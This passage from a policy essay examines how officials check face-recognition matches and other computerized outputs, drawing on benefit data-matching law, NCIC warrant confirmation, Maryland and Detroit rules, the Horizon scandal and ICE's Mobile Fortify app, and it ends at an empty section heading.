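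The main argument for evidence from a separate source is that it is unlikely to repeat the first mistake. A strong resemblance can lead both the software and every later reviewer to the wrong man, but stolen watches found in his apartment are evidence that doesn't depend on his face. For both the match and the watches to be misleading, two unrelated errors would have to implicate the same man, which is much less likely than several people being misled by one resemblance. Officials also need no special skill to apply the rule. They can read a time card that puts the man at work across town without understanding similarity scores or being good at comparing faces.

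"Facts obtained without the output" should mean evidence that would still point to the man if the match were wrong. The watches meet this test, even though nobody would have searched the apartment without the match. A clerk's identification may not, because the man's resemblance to the thief could mislead both the clerk and the software.

### The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act

Congress adopted a version of this rule for benefits in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act, the main US law on federal records about individuals. The current text, available on GovInfo, covers computer matches that agencies run to check who qualifies for federal benefits, among other uses. An agency may not suspend or cut a benefit, issue a final denial, or take any other adverse action because of a match until it has independently verified the information,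 told the person what it found, and given them time to respond.

The Act defines independent verification more precisely than most rules do. The agency must investigate and confirm the specific information it means to use against the person. For income or assets, this includes the amount, whether she "actually has or had access" to the money for her own use, and when she had it.

Suppose a disability benefit allows savings of no more than $2,000, and a match with Treasury records finds $9,000 of savings bonds in a recipient's name. The $9,000 might be the bonds' face value rather than their current value. The Treasury file might be out of date, and the recipient might have cashed the bonds a year before she applied. Or her grandmother might have bought the bonds, put both names on them and kept them in her own desk. In that case, every Treasury record would be correct, but cutting the recipient's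 benefit could still be a mistake.

The Act lists the facts to confirm but not where the confirmation must come from. An agency might ask the Treasury to check the same record again and claim to have verified the bonds. That would catch a transmission error, but not a bond registered under the wrong Social Security number. The question about access makes this shortcut harder to defend. The Treasury's records don't show who keeps the bonds, so someone has to ask the woman or her grandmother.

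The notice must state the agency's findings and explain that the person can contest them. She then has the time the program's rules allow to respond or, if they set no period, 30 days from the mailing. The agency may act sooner if it determines that waiting could threaten public health or safety. Verification is a separate requirement, so the agency can't send a letter and treat her silence as proof, which is roughly what Australia's welfare agency did in its disastrous Robodebt scheme.

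Every agency that takes part in matching must have a Data Integrity Board of senior officials, which includes the agency's inspector general, if it has one, though not as chair. Since 1990, the board has been able to excuse the agency from verifying a match if two conditions hold. The information must be limited to a person's identity and the amount that the agency supplying the records pays her under a federal benefit program, and there must be "a high degree of confidence" that the information is accurate.

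The exception is narrow. If a state welfare office asks the Social Security Administration how much it pays a claimant, the answer comes from the agency that issues the payments, so there is hardly a better source to check it against. Wages are different because an agency's wage file only records what an employer reported paying. Even with benefits, the payments may have gone to someone else with a similar name. But the board can waive only the verification, so the claimant still gets a notice and time to object.

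### Do Not Pay

The Treasury runs Do Not Pay, a portal where agencies screen people and companies against databases before paying them. Under the 1988 Act, agencies normally need a written matching agreement before they exchange records for a match. The agreement must include an estimate of the savings and any assessments of the records' accuracy. It lasts up to 18 months and can be renewed for one year.

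In March 2025 an executive order told the Treasury to waive these agreements where the law allowed. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, a memorandum from the White House budget director (Vought, 2025), set the terms of a four-year waiver. The Treasury Secretary authorized the waiver on September 3 (Federal Register, 2025). It covers grants, insurance claims, medical care and many other payments, though not salaries, and applies to state agencies that run federally funded programs.

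Vought states that under the waiver, agencies must still independently verify the results of a match and give people notice and a chance to contest them. But a simpler data-sharing agreement replaces the matching agreement. It must describe how the agency will verify matches, but it need not include an estimate of savings or an assessment of the records' accuracy. An official checking a flag may therefore know less about how often the database that produced it is wrong.

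She may also have more flags to check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*, the executive order is based on the presumption that lower administrative barriers will lead more agencies to use the system. The same legal duty would then apply to many more matches, and the waiver provides no staff to check them.

Timing could also cause problems, because Do Not Pay screens people before the government pays them, and the easiest response to a flag is to hold the money. For someone who already receives a benefit, that is a suspension, which the 1988 Act forbids until the agency has verified the flag, sent the notice and waited. The Act protects new applicants less clearly. It prohibits a "final denial", so an agency could probably leave an application pending while it checks, which may be almost as harmful as a denial to an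 applicant with no other income.

### Wanted persons and drug tests

Police officers have long followed a similar rule when a database search shows that someone is wanted. Police agencies across the country enter records of wanted people, stolen cars and other items into the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) database. An officer at a traffic stop can search it and get an answer at once. The FBI's description, *National Crime Information Center (NCIC)*, archived in 2017, warns that a hit is not probable cause. The officer's agency has to ask the agency that entered the record whether the record is accurate and up to date.

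The Department of Justice's terms for agencies using the database require this confirmation to establish that the person or property is identical to the one in the record and that the warrant or theft report is still outstanding. If the person is wanted in another state, the agency that entered the record must also decide whether to extradite him. Department of Justice guidance allows ten minutes to answer an urgent request, as when the officer needs the answer to establish probable cause, and one hour for a routine one.

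Illinois State Police rules let an officer detain a driver at the scene on an unconfirmed hit alone. But the officer doesn't have probable cause for an arrest until the originating authority has confirmed the hit and the confirmation is on record.

The agency that entered the record is a better source than the NCIC database because it has the warrant, or can get it from the court, while the database has only what someone typed in. If a judge withdrew the warrant on Monday and nobody updated the database, a call to the agency should reveal this. The call won't help if a thief gave his brother's name when the police booked him, because the warrant will then name the brother and the agency will correctly confirm that it is outstanding. To catch that mistake, somebody would have to compare the brother's fingerprints with the thief's.

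The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises court systems, argues that automating the exchange of warrant data between courts and police makes confirmation unnecessary. Automation could well solve the problem of withdrawn warrants, but it would not establish whether the John Smith in front of an officer is the John Smith in the record.

Drug testing gets separate evidence from a second chemical method. In US federal workplace testing, a laboratory usually screens an employee's urine with an immunoassay, whose antibodies attach to drug molecules. The screen is cheap and fast, but the antibodies can also attach to molecules of a similar shape, so certain cold medicines can cause a positive result for amphetamines. Running the same screen again would probably give the same wrong answer, because the medicine is still in the urine. The laboratory therefore has to test a fresh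 portion by another method before it reports a positive result, typically mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules apart and identifies the drug by the masses of the pieces.

Both tests use urine from the same cup, so if the collector wrote the wrong name on it, the results will agree but be attributed to the wrong employee. Mass spectrometry also can't show why a drug is present. Morphine, for example, can come from poppy seeds or some prescribed painkillers. A physician called a medical review officer therefore asks the employee about legitimate explanations before reporting a positive test to the employer. The savings bonds in the desk may also have an innocent explanation that no record contains.

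### Maryland's two standards

Police rules on face recognition are often weaker than this. Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Facial Recognition*, deputies may not use a potential match as "the sole basis for an arrest". Almost any second fact would satisfy that wording. A detective could add that the suspect lives two miles from the crime scene, or that she compared the photographs herself and thought they matched.

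Maryland's *Senate Bill 182*, which took effect in October 2024, contains this standard and a stricter one. Under section 2-502 of the state's criminal procedure code, which the bill added, face recognition results may not be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. Police may use the results for either purpose only with the support of "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification".

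The word "additional" rules out the match itself. "Independently obtained" should rule out evidence that merely repeats the match, though the law does not define the phrase. The rest of the wording may be the most demanding part, because it could require the other evidence to establish probable cause without the match. A prosecutor could argue that the evidence only has to support the match, and that the two together may establish probable cause. The grammar favors the stricter reading, but a court could accept either.

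The law also uses "independently" for a check by a person. Before police use a result for any purpose in an investigation, someone with the required training must have "independently verified" it. This requirement is in a different section from section 2-502's requirement for independent evidence, and a case must meet both. Because the wording is similar, a detective could easily mistake a trained colleague's agreement for the independent evidence.

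The law limits face searches to certain crimes, including crimes of violence, human trafficking and stalking. A judge may consider the results when issuing a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but prosecutors may not introduce them at trial. If police break the rules on which crimes qualify or on review by a trained person, the state generally can't use the result or any evidence that came from it in court. That penalty does not apply to violations of section 2-502, so a defendant whose arrest rested on a match alone would have to rely on the ordinary law of probable cause.

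Neither standard makes clear whether a lineup counts as independent evidence. A witness may pick the wrong person for the same reason the software did, because that person resembles the culprit. In August 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland wrote to the state police asking them not to accept lineups as independent evidence. The letter lists six wrongful arrests, one of them in Maryland. The group argues that in each case police obtained a warrant using only a false face match and a person's mistaken identification.

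The state's model policy, the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), does not take up the suggestion. It repeats the requirement for independently obtained evidence but does not specify whether a lineup meets it. It does forbid officers to tell a witness, before a lineup, that face recognition picked out the suspect. This is a good rule because a witness who hears that a computer has found the culprit may dismiss her own doubts, but it does not address the resemblance itself.

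The policy sets a minimum that local forces can add to. Government Technology's *Safeguards Absent in Maryland Facial Recognition Policy* reports that Montgomery County's police bar detectives from putting the photograph the search returned into a photo lineup. Detectives have to find another picture of the same man. That may help a little, since the new picture may look less like the thief, but it still shows the man the software selected.

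### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, city police sent a blurry still from the store's security video to the state police, whose face search returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams. He was not the thief and had been nowhere near the store.

Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed the lineup to a loss-prevention contractor for Shinola, who picked him. The contractor hadn't been in the store that day and had only watched the same security video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant but left out information that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty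 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The detective had two pieces of evidence, a face match and an identification, but both came from the same poor recording. More people could have watched it and agreed that it showed Williams without making the case stronger. Asking where Williams had been that day might have ended the case.

Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes the police as later calling their own work "shoddy". In a statement included in the piece, the department says the policy it adopted after the arrest required "three independent sign offs" on a match and treated the match only as a tip. Despite these safeguards, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023. She was eight months pregnant, and the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. According to the ACLU of Maryland, the police followed up the match only with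 a photo lineup, in which the witness chose her. Woodruff's case is strong evidence against relying on reviewers and a "lead only" warning without specifying what other evidence the police need.

### The Detroit settlement

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and agreed to new rules on face searches and lineups. A federal court can enforce the rules for four years, and the city may not weaken them during that time. The rules, whose text the ACLU of Maryland attached to its letter, close most of the gaps that Maryland left.

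The police may not hold a photo lineup on the basis of a face match alone. A supervisor must first confirm that there is "an independent basis supported by reliable evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. This rule keeps the lineup from being the first test of a name that came from software, even though police usually hold lineups to get evidence. Even with that evidence, the lineup may not include the image that the search produced. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect, and must show the photographs one at a time, so that the witness can't simply choose whoever looks most like the culprit. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may be the witness, which would have excluded the Shinola contractor.

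A detective also may not arrest anyone or request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup identification. The directive requires "additional independent reliable evidence", such as phone data, DNA, eyewitness testimony or a timeline of events.

The detective must also write down what else she did. Her form has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint match, the results of warrants for phone and social media records, and witness statements, with space for anything else. Her commanding officer and the officer in charge of investigative operations must then both approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. Their job is easier than a face examiner's because they can ask what evidence remains without the face match and the lineup.

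These steps follow the face examiners' own checks. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign the match before a detective receives it. Their report shows the original probe image beside any edited version and says how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returned only one, the police should ask why the other five did not resemble the thief.

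The settlement binds only Detroit, but a federal judge in Kentucky has since found a similar limit in the Constitution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came early in the case, and the detective may still show that he had other evidence. The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough, which Detroit's rules specify in detail.

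### A shop theft under the Detroit rules

Suppose a man takes five watches from a Detroit jewelry shop while the clerk's back is turned. The police can't run a face search, because they may use the technology only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion. The theft that led to Williams's arrest would no longer qualify. Now suppose the thief shoves the clerk on his way out, which can turn a theft into a robbery in Michigan. The police run a search, and it returns a man named Cole. On a fair reading, the rules would treat the evidence a detective might have next as follows.

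| Evidence | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two examiners and a supervisor agree on the match | No | They compared the same two faces |
| The clerk picks Cole from a lineup | Not with the match alone | Cole may only look like the thief |
| A security manager who watched the video picks Cole | No | She did not see the thief in person |
| Cole has been arrested before | No | The search covered arrest photographs, so this is true of almost anyone it returns |
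| Cole's fingerprint is inside the locked display case | Yes | It does not depend on his face, and customers can't reach there |
| A pawnshop recorded Cole's ID when he sold one of the watches | Yes | It ties him to the stolen goods, though he may have bought the watch from the thief |
| The clerk noted the getaway car's plate, and the car is Cole's | Yes | She wrote it down before anyone ran a search |
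| Cole's phone was near the shop at the time | Yes, but weakly | So were many other people's phones |
| Cole's employer has him clocked in across town | Yes, in his favor | It should end the case unless someone else used his card |

Witness statements are harder to classify. The directive lists eyewitness testimony as an example of other evidence, and the form has a box for it. If the clerk recognized the thief as a man who used to deliver her packages, and Cole once had that job, her statement is valuable. If she says only that the thief was tall and wore a gray jacket, that description fits thousands of people. A detective could tick the same box for both statements, so the two senior officers need to read the statement as well as the form.

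Police generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to get someone's past locations from a phone company. Detroit's corroboration rule covers arrests and arrest warrants but does not mention search warrants. A detective might therefore use the match to get Cole's phone records, then use those records to justify arresting him. The records would be separate evidence, but if Cole is innocent, the police will have looked through records of his movements because he resembles a thief. Maryland's wording seems to prevent this, since a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause at any point in an investigation.

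### Delay, lost cases and small crimes

Finding separate evidence takes time. A robber may rob again while detectives wait for a phone company to answer, and a benefit agency may pay another month's money to someone who doesn't qualify. With benefits, though, acting too soon can do much more harm than waiting. A 30-day wait on a correct match costs the agency about one monthly payment, which it can try to recover, but a family may miss the rent if the agency acts at once on a wrong match.

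Requiring separate evidence is harder to defend for violent crime. The 1988 Act has an exception for public safety, but Detroit's corroboration rule has none. Supporters can point out that the police can still watch a suspect, ask him to talk, and find out where he was, and that in an emergency there will often be other evidence already, such as a victim who knows her attacker. But there won't always be, and a department that followed the rule strictly would sometimes leave a dangerous person free for a few more days.

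Some cases will fail under such rules. Detroit's figures suggest that the rules can greatly reduce the use of face recognition. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reported in 2026 that the city's police ran nine face searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and about 100 in 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead. In 2020 the police made 115 requests, and about 60% of them returned a possible match. The department attributes the decline to its stricter policies. It has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody knows how many more offenders it would have caught, or how many innocent people it would have investigated, had it kept searching as often.

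Searches may have declined because detectives had been arresting people on matches they couldn't corroborate, in which case the rule is working. Or detectives may be skipping searches that would have helped, to avoid the forms and signatures. An ACLU lawyer told BridgeDetroit that the policies were having their intended effect and that the right number of searches was zero. The decline is more worrying if face searches generate useful leads. Searches can also help innocent people. In a Baltimore Sun article republished by Government Technology, a Montgomery County police captain said his department had used one to clear a man whom members of the public had wrongly named as the attacker in a photograph.

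Small crimes are the hardest case for this view, because a shop theft may leave no evidence except the video. Requiring other evidence then effectively closes the case, and a shopkeeper who loses stock every week may reasonably feel that the law no longer protects her. Detroit and Maryland have largely avoided the problem by not allowing face searches for such crimes. Supporters of the rule reply that a wrongful arrest is no less serious when the crime is minor; Williams was held for thirty hours over a theft of watches.

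As a compromise, an uncorroborated match could justify something milder than an arrest, just as an unconfirmed NCIC hit justifies a short detention. The police could write to the suspect and invite him to explain where he was. Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank, and a conversation before his arrest might have spared him jail. But this shifts some of the verification onto the suspect, who may not be able to do it. Police came for Williams more than a year after the theft, and few people can prove where they were on an ordinary afternoon that long ago.

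## The cases for requiring no further check and for banning the use

Rules that require a reviewer, a second reviewer or separate evidence are all based on the assumptions that checking each output does more good than harm and that officials can safely use a properly checked output. Some people would let officials act directly on the outputs of an accurate system because they think the checks cause too many mistakes. Others would ban certain systems because they doubt that any check can make them safe.

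### When checking adds mistakes

Suppose passport gates compare a million travelers with their passport photographs and make 100 mistakes, or one in 10,000. An officer who spent two minutes rechecking each result would need more than 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work. If she wrongly overruled 1% of the correct results, she would add almost 10,000 mistakes while fixing at most 100.

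Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she overrules. Her check reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

At the passport gates, the system's error rate, *e*, is 0.0001. Even if the officer caught every mistake, she would reduce the total number of errors only if she overruled fewer than about one in 10,000 correct results. Few people can compare strangers' faces that reliably, and a more accurate system would be even harder for her to improve on.

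Testing can also reveal faults that no individual reviewer would notice. If the gates fail twice as often for women over 70, an officer who sees three such failures a year will probably attribute them to chance. A laboratory that runs 100,000 comparisons will find the pattern, and the developer can then fix it at every airport. On this view, an agency protects the public better by spending its money on testing than on staff to check individual results.

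The argument works well for passport gates, but the inequality gives every mistake equal weight. A traveler whom the officer wrongly doubts may lose five minutes at a staffed desk, whereas a man whom the police arrest on a false match may lose his job. A fairly error-prone reviewer could be worth having if she prevented a few wrongful arrests, even if the police lost some leads as a result. The argument also requires a value for *e*, and the published tests don't provide one for the searches that lead to arrests.

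### Accuracy on good photographs and bad ones

NIST runs the best-known public tests of face search, and companies compete for places in its rankings. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm was among the top performers in the latest results, and ROC (2025) advertised itself as the leading Western vendor for investigative searches. The error rates behind such rankings are very low. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a system from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery, at a threshold that let through a false candidate in one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in it. The IDEMIA algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested did even better.

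But photos of burglars usually aren't posed portraits. In 2018, when the best algorithms already missed fewer than 0.2% of people in a gallery of 12 million, NIST warned that these results depended on good portraits. For at least 10% of images, those of poor quality or showing a face that had aged a lot, the system often found the right person but with a score no better than a false match would get. NIST concluded that a human had to decide in those cases.

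Algorithms have improved a good deal since 2018, but they can't recover details that the camera never recorded. A face that fills a square 112 pixels wide gives the software 12,544 pixels. If the thief was far from the camera and his face is only 20 pixels wide, the software has 400. Enlarging the picture adds pixels but no information about him. In *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a report for the research organization RAND, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) note that a low-resolution image can correspond to many realistic sharp ones. Several different men could have produced the same blur, and the software can't determine which one did.

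Error rates depend on test conditions even when the photographs are fairly clear. The RAND report cites an experiment on identifying the dead in which the best algorithm had an error rate of 1.5% overall but 13.2% in the condition most like real forensic work. Humans typically get about 20% of such comparisons wrong, so the algorithm may still have been more accurate. But an agency that relied on the 1.5% figure would have seen about nine times as many mistakes as it expected.

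The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* makes the same point about surveillance images, where accuracy is much lower and harder to measure. Kinsey, like Garvie, complains in *Written Statement of K Kinsey* that there is no public, independent test of face recognition as police use it. Supporters of testing could reasonably ask for one, but until they have it, they can't show that testing protects a suspect better than a reviewer does.

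### The presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone has tested the system.

The law used to be stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly before a court could rely on its records. Following a recommendation by the Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, Parliament repealed the section in 1999 and the presumption replaced it. In most cases the presumption saves time at little risk, since no one has to call an engineer to prove, for example, that a phone displayed a text message correctly.

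The Post Office prosecutions showed how badly relying on computer output without further checks could go wrong. The Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money from the subpostmaster and prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Software faults had caused many of these shortfalls. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* reports more than 900 wrongful convictions.

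A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records that would have revealed one. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for such records before her trial but did not get the ones she needed. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

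The wrongful Horizon convictions had other causes besides the presumption that computers work correctly. The Post Office failed to disclose problems it knew about, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to avoid prison. But if prosecutors had needed to prove that Horizon was working, they would have had to look for those problems.

The courts never asked for statistical testing of Horizon, so someone who favors such testing could fairly reply that the case is an argument against assuming a system is accurate, not against measuring whether it is. But measurement might not have saved Misra. Horizon produced correct accounts for most branches on most days and might have scored well on average, while she needed someone to find out whether the money was missing from her own branch.

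Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objects that computer scientists do not presume all software to be reliable. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports the government's worry that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The government has suggested distinguishing ordinary digital records, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. This would be a sensible distinction, because a shortfall calculated by Horizon depends on the program calculating correctly, while a text message written by a person does not.

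Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice ran a 12-week call for evidence from January 2025. The public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, and some time later the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent change. The Starmer government, which opened the review, ended in 2026, so any decision may fall to its successor.

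### Mobile Fortify

Subpostmasters got a trial, but US immigration officers may detain people within minutes of identifying them on the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases. According to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026), it returns biographical details and whether the person has an order of removal (a deportation order). The Department of Homeland Security launched the app in the spring of 2025, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use it.

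Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that ICE officials told the committee an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, they also said that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien.

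This goes beyond skipping a check, because it lets an officer disregard contrary evidence she already has. She might have reason to doubt a birth certificate, which has no photograph and could belong to someone else, but that is a reason to check further, perhaps by taking fingerprints, rather than to trust the face match. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from a group of privacy and civil-rights organizations, says that other parts of DHS do not treat a face match as definitive, and that its signers know of no other US law enforcement agency whose policy does. The letter cites a report that ICE wrongly judged at least one US citizen deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity".

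The size of the gallery makes the policy especially risky. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on databases of more than 1.2 billion face images. Multiplying that number by a few possible false match rates, starting with Apple's figure for unlocking a phone, gives the expected number of false matches per search.

| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches among 1.2 billion images |
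|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1.2 trillion | 0.001 |

These figures apply only if the app compares the face with every image. It may search only some of them, and several images may show the same person, so the number of different strangers could be much lower. If it does search them all, it would have to achieve the rate in the last row to return a false match in only one search in 1,000, as in the NEC test.

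Suppose the system produced only one false match per 1,000 searches. A lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed in January 2026, cited in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, puts the number of field uses at more than 100,000. If none of the people searched were in the databases, that rate would still produce about 100 false matches. Many people would be in the databases, which would lower the number, but photos of reluctant people on dark streets would raise it because they are worse than passport portraits.

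DHS told the Washington Post that the app has formal privacy oversight and strict limits on data access, use and retention. These may protect people's photographs, but they don't settle what an officer should do when a match conflicts with a document. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that the Illinois complaint also links the app's spread to a rollback of the department's internal safeguards. A 2023 directive had required bias testing, among other things. This should trouble anyone who defends acting on matches without individual checks, because that defense rests on testing.

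Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes how an officer in Oregon photographed a woman, known in court papers as M-J-M-A-, during an operation against farm workers. The app, Mobile Fortify, returned a "similar person", and the officer was not sure whether it was her. A second search returned someone else. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai noted that only fingerprinting could have made the identification certain. The officer did not treat the match as definitive, but she was still detained. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would discourage agents from stopping to resolve doubts.

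In February 2026 Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction in *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* after finding that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests in Oregon. Officers had arrested people without a warrant and without properly assessing whether each person was likely to escape before officers could get one. The injunction concerns these arrests, not the app. It stays in force during the lawsuit (NPR, 2026), but the government appealed in April (Yoder, 2026).

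The practice may spread. In June, Cox reported that an internal DHS document describes a plan to give a similar app to potentially more than 1,000 local police agencies. Their officers would judge immigration status, which most of them have never been trained to do.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that officers will treat a match as proof however it is labeled in the policy. Peterson's *Facial Recognition Roadmap* quotes an interviewee from a civil-rights organization as saying, "People trust FR more than their own eyes". The psychologist Margaret Kovera also argues in the Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013* that wrongful arrests usually come from cases in which police have no leads except a camera image. Before face search, such a case would have stalled. Now the police can quickly find several people who resemble the person in the image, and they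 may have no other evidence to suggest that these people are innocent.

Porcha Woodruff's arrest supports the argument for a ban, since Detroit's policy already treated facial recognition matches as leads by then. But the failure of a badly written rule doesn't prove that the city's later, stricter rules will fail too. Auditors could help establish how often police follow such rules. A ban is easier to audit, because any search violates it and an inspector needn't judge whether the corroboration was good enough.

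The other argument for a ban would apply even if every match were correct. Peterson and colleagues observe that practical limits have always restrained police power. An officer who wants to know who is at a demonstration has to stop people one at a time and ask for identification, so she can't identify everyone, but a camera with face recognition could. The RAND report gives the example of police identifying everyone near a drug-treatment center after a crime. Verification would not help the patients, because it would only confirm that the police had identified them correctly.

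Officials may also misuse accurate information. In Minneapolis, the report says, 58 police officers looked up a fellow officer's address, age and other personal details without legal justification. They could do this because they knew her name. Face recognition would let them do the same to a stranger they had seen in a bar. Bloomberg News reports that federal agents have already used DHS face databases while detaining American protesters.

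This second argument is strong against scanning crowds but weaker against searching for one burglar, whom the police have good reason to identify. It may justify banning live face recognition while permitting searches after serious crimes. Supporters of a complete ban would answer that once the police own the system, they will find new uses for it.

### Bans and their exceptions

San Francisco became the first large US city to ban police face recognition in 2019. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Minneapolis in 2021. These bans bind the cities' own departments, so they don't stop a federal immigration officer from using Mobile Fortify on a San Francisco street. Several other places adopted restrictions and soon loosened them.

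| Place | Original restriction | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Police ban, 2020 | From 2021, police may search lawfully seized devices for particular faces in child sexual exploitation cases |
| New Orleans | Police ban, 2020 | From 2022, police may use face searches to investigate violent crime |
| Virginia | Local police ban without specific legislative approval, 2021 | From 2022, local police may use approved systems for listed purposes |
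| California | Three-year ban on use with police body cameras, from 2020 | The ban expired at the start of 2023 |

Vermont's exception is narrow, and it is hard to object to officers searching a suspect's computer for pictures of a missing child. New Orleans made a much larger change during a surge in murders, and many supporters of its original ban opposed the change.

Virginia's law combines elements of both positions. Police may use only an algorithm that achieved at least 98% true positives in a NIST evaluation, and they may not cite a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause, but a defendant may use a match as evidence of innocence. The ban on citing matches protects innocent people more than the accuracy requirement does. A true positive rate measures how often a system finds people who are in the gallery, but not how often it returns a stranger when the right person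 is absent.

### What police say they would lose

Police organizations reply that a ban would leave more crimes unsolved. American police solve only about half of murders, and the Major Cities Chiefs Association and the Major County Sheriffs of America have called face recognition an "investigative assistant", according to Biometric Update's *US Senators seek balance between facial recognition benefits, risks for investigations*. These groups don't ask for unchecked use. Biometric Update's *Disclose facial recognition in discovery, no live biometric surveillance* summarizes the chiefs' guidance, which recommends trained specialists from outside the investigation and a second examiner, and advises against real-time surveillance. In Biometric Update's *Cops in 5 nations see a way to use facial recognition*, police from five countries similarly say that a trained person should review every result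 and that detectives should treat it as a lead, not probable cause.

The RAND report partly supports this reply. Its researchers interviewed 19 people, including police officers, civil-rights advocates and software executives, and reviewed existing research and policies. They think face recognition could help solve more crimes, and that it might reduce mistaken identifications by narrowing the list of suspects early, since eyewitnesses are unreliable. But they say nobody has measured these benefits or weighed them against the risks, and they do not recommend a particular policy.

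A search can also help someone the police have wrongly accused. Florida prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide after a Mustang crashed in Fort Myers in 2017, claiming he had been driving. He said he had been the passenger. A passerby had pulled him from the wreck, but the police had not taken the man's name. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition used to exonerate suspect on trial over traffic fatality* reports that Clearview AI let Conlyn's lawyers search its collection of photographs from the web. They identified the passerby from police body-camera video, he confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

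The match in Conlyn's case was only a lead, and the witness's account cleared him. His lawyers ran the search, so a ban that applied only to police might not have prevented it. Still, most defendants can't count on a company to give them free access, and police who could run such a search at the start might avoid charging the wrong person.

The Innocence Project's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong* proposes a moratorium on face recognition in criminal cases until research establishes its validity and affected communities have had a say. Researchers could still study the tool during a moratorium. They could take old cases in which DNA later identified the culprit, run the original camera images through the software, and count how often detectives working from the results would have pursued someone else.

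## Does an officer's own visual comparison corroborate a face match?

Many police rules forbid an arrest based solely on a face match but don't specify what else a detective needs. The easiest thing to add is her own opinion. She compares the candidate's driver's license photograph with the security video and writes in her warrant application that the features match. Some policies almost encourage this. A police order in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tells officers to rely on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search results, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. A judge who reads the detective's application may think there are two pieces of evidence against the suspect. How much the detective's opinion adds depends largely on how the police found the suspect.

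### The arrest of Angela Lipps

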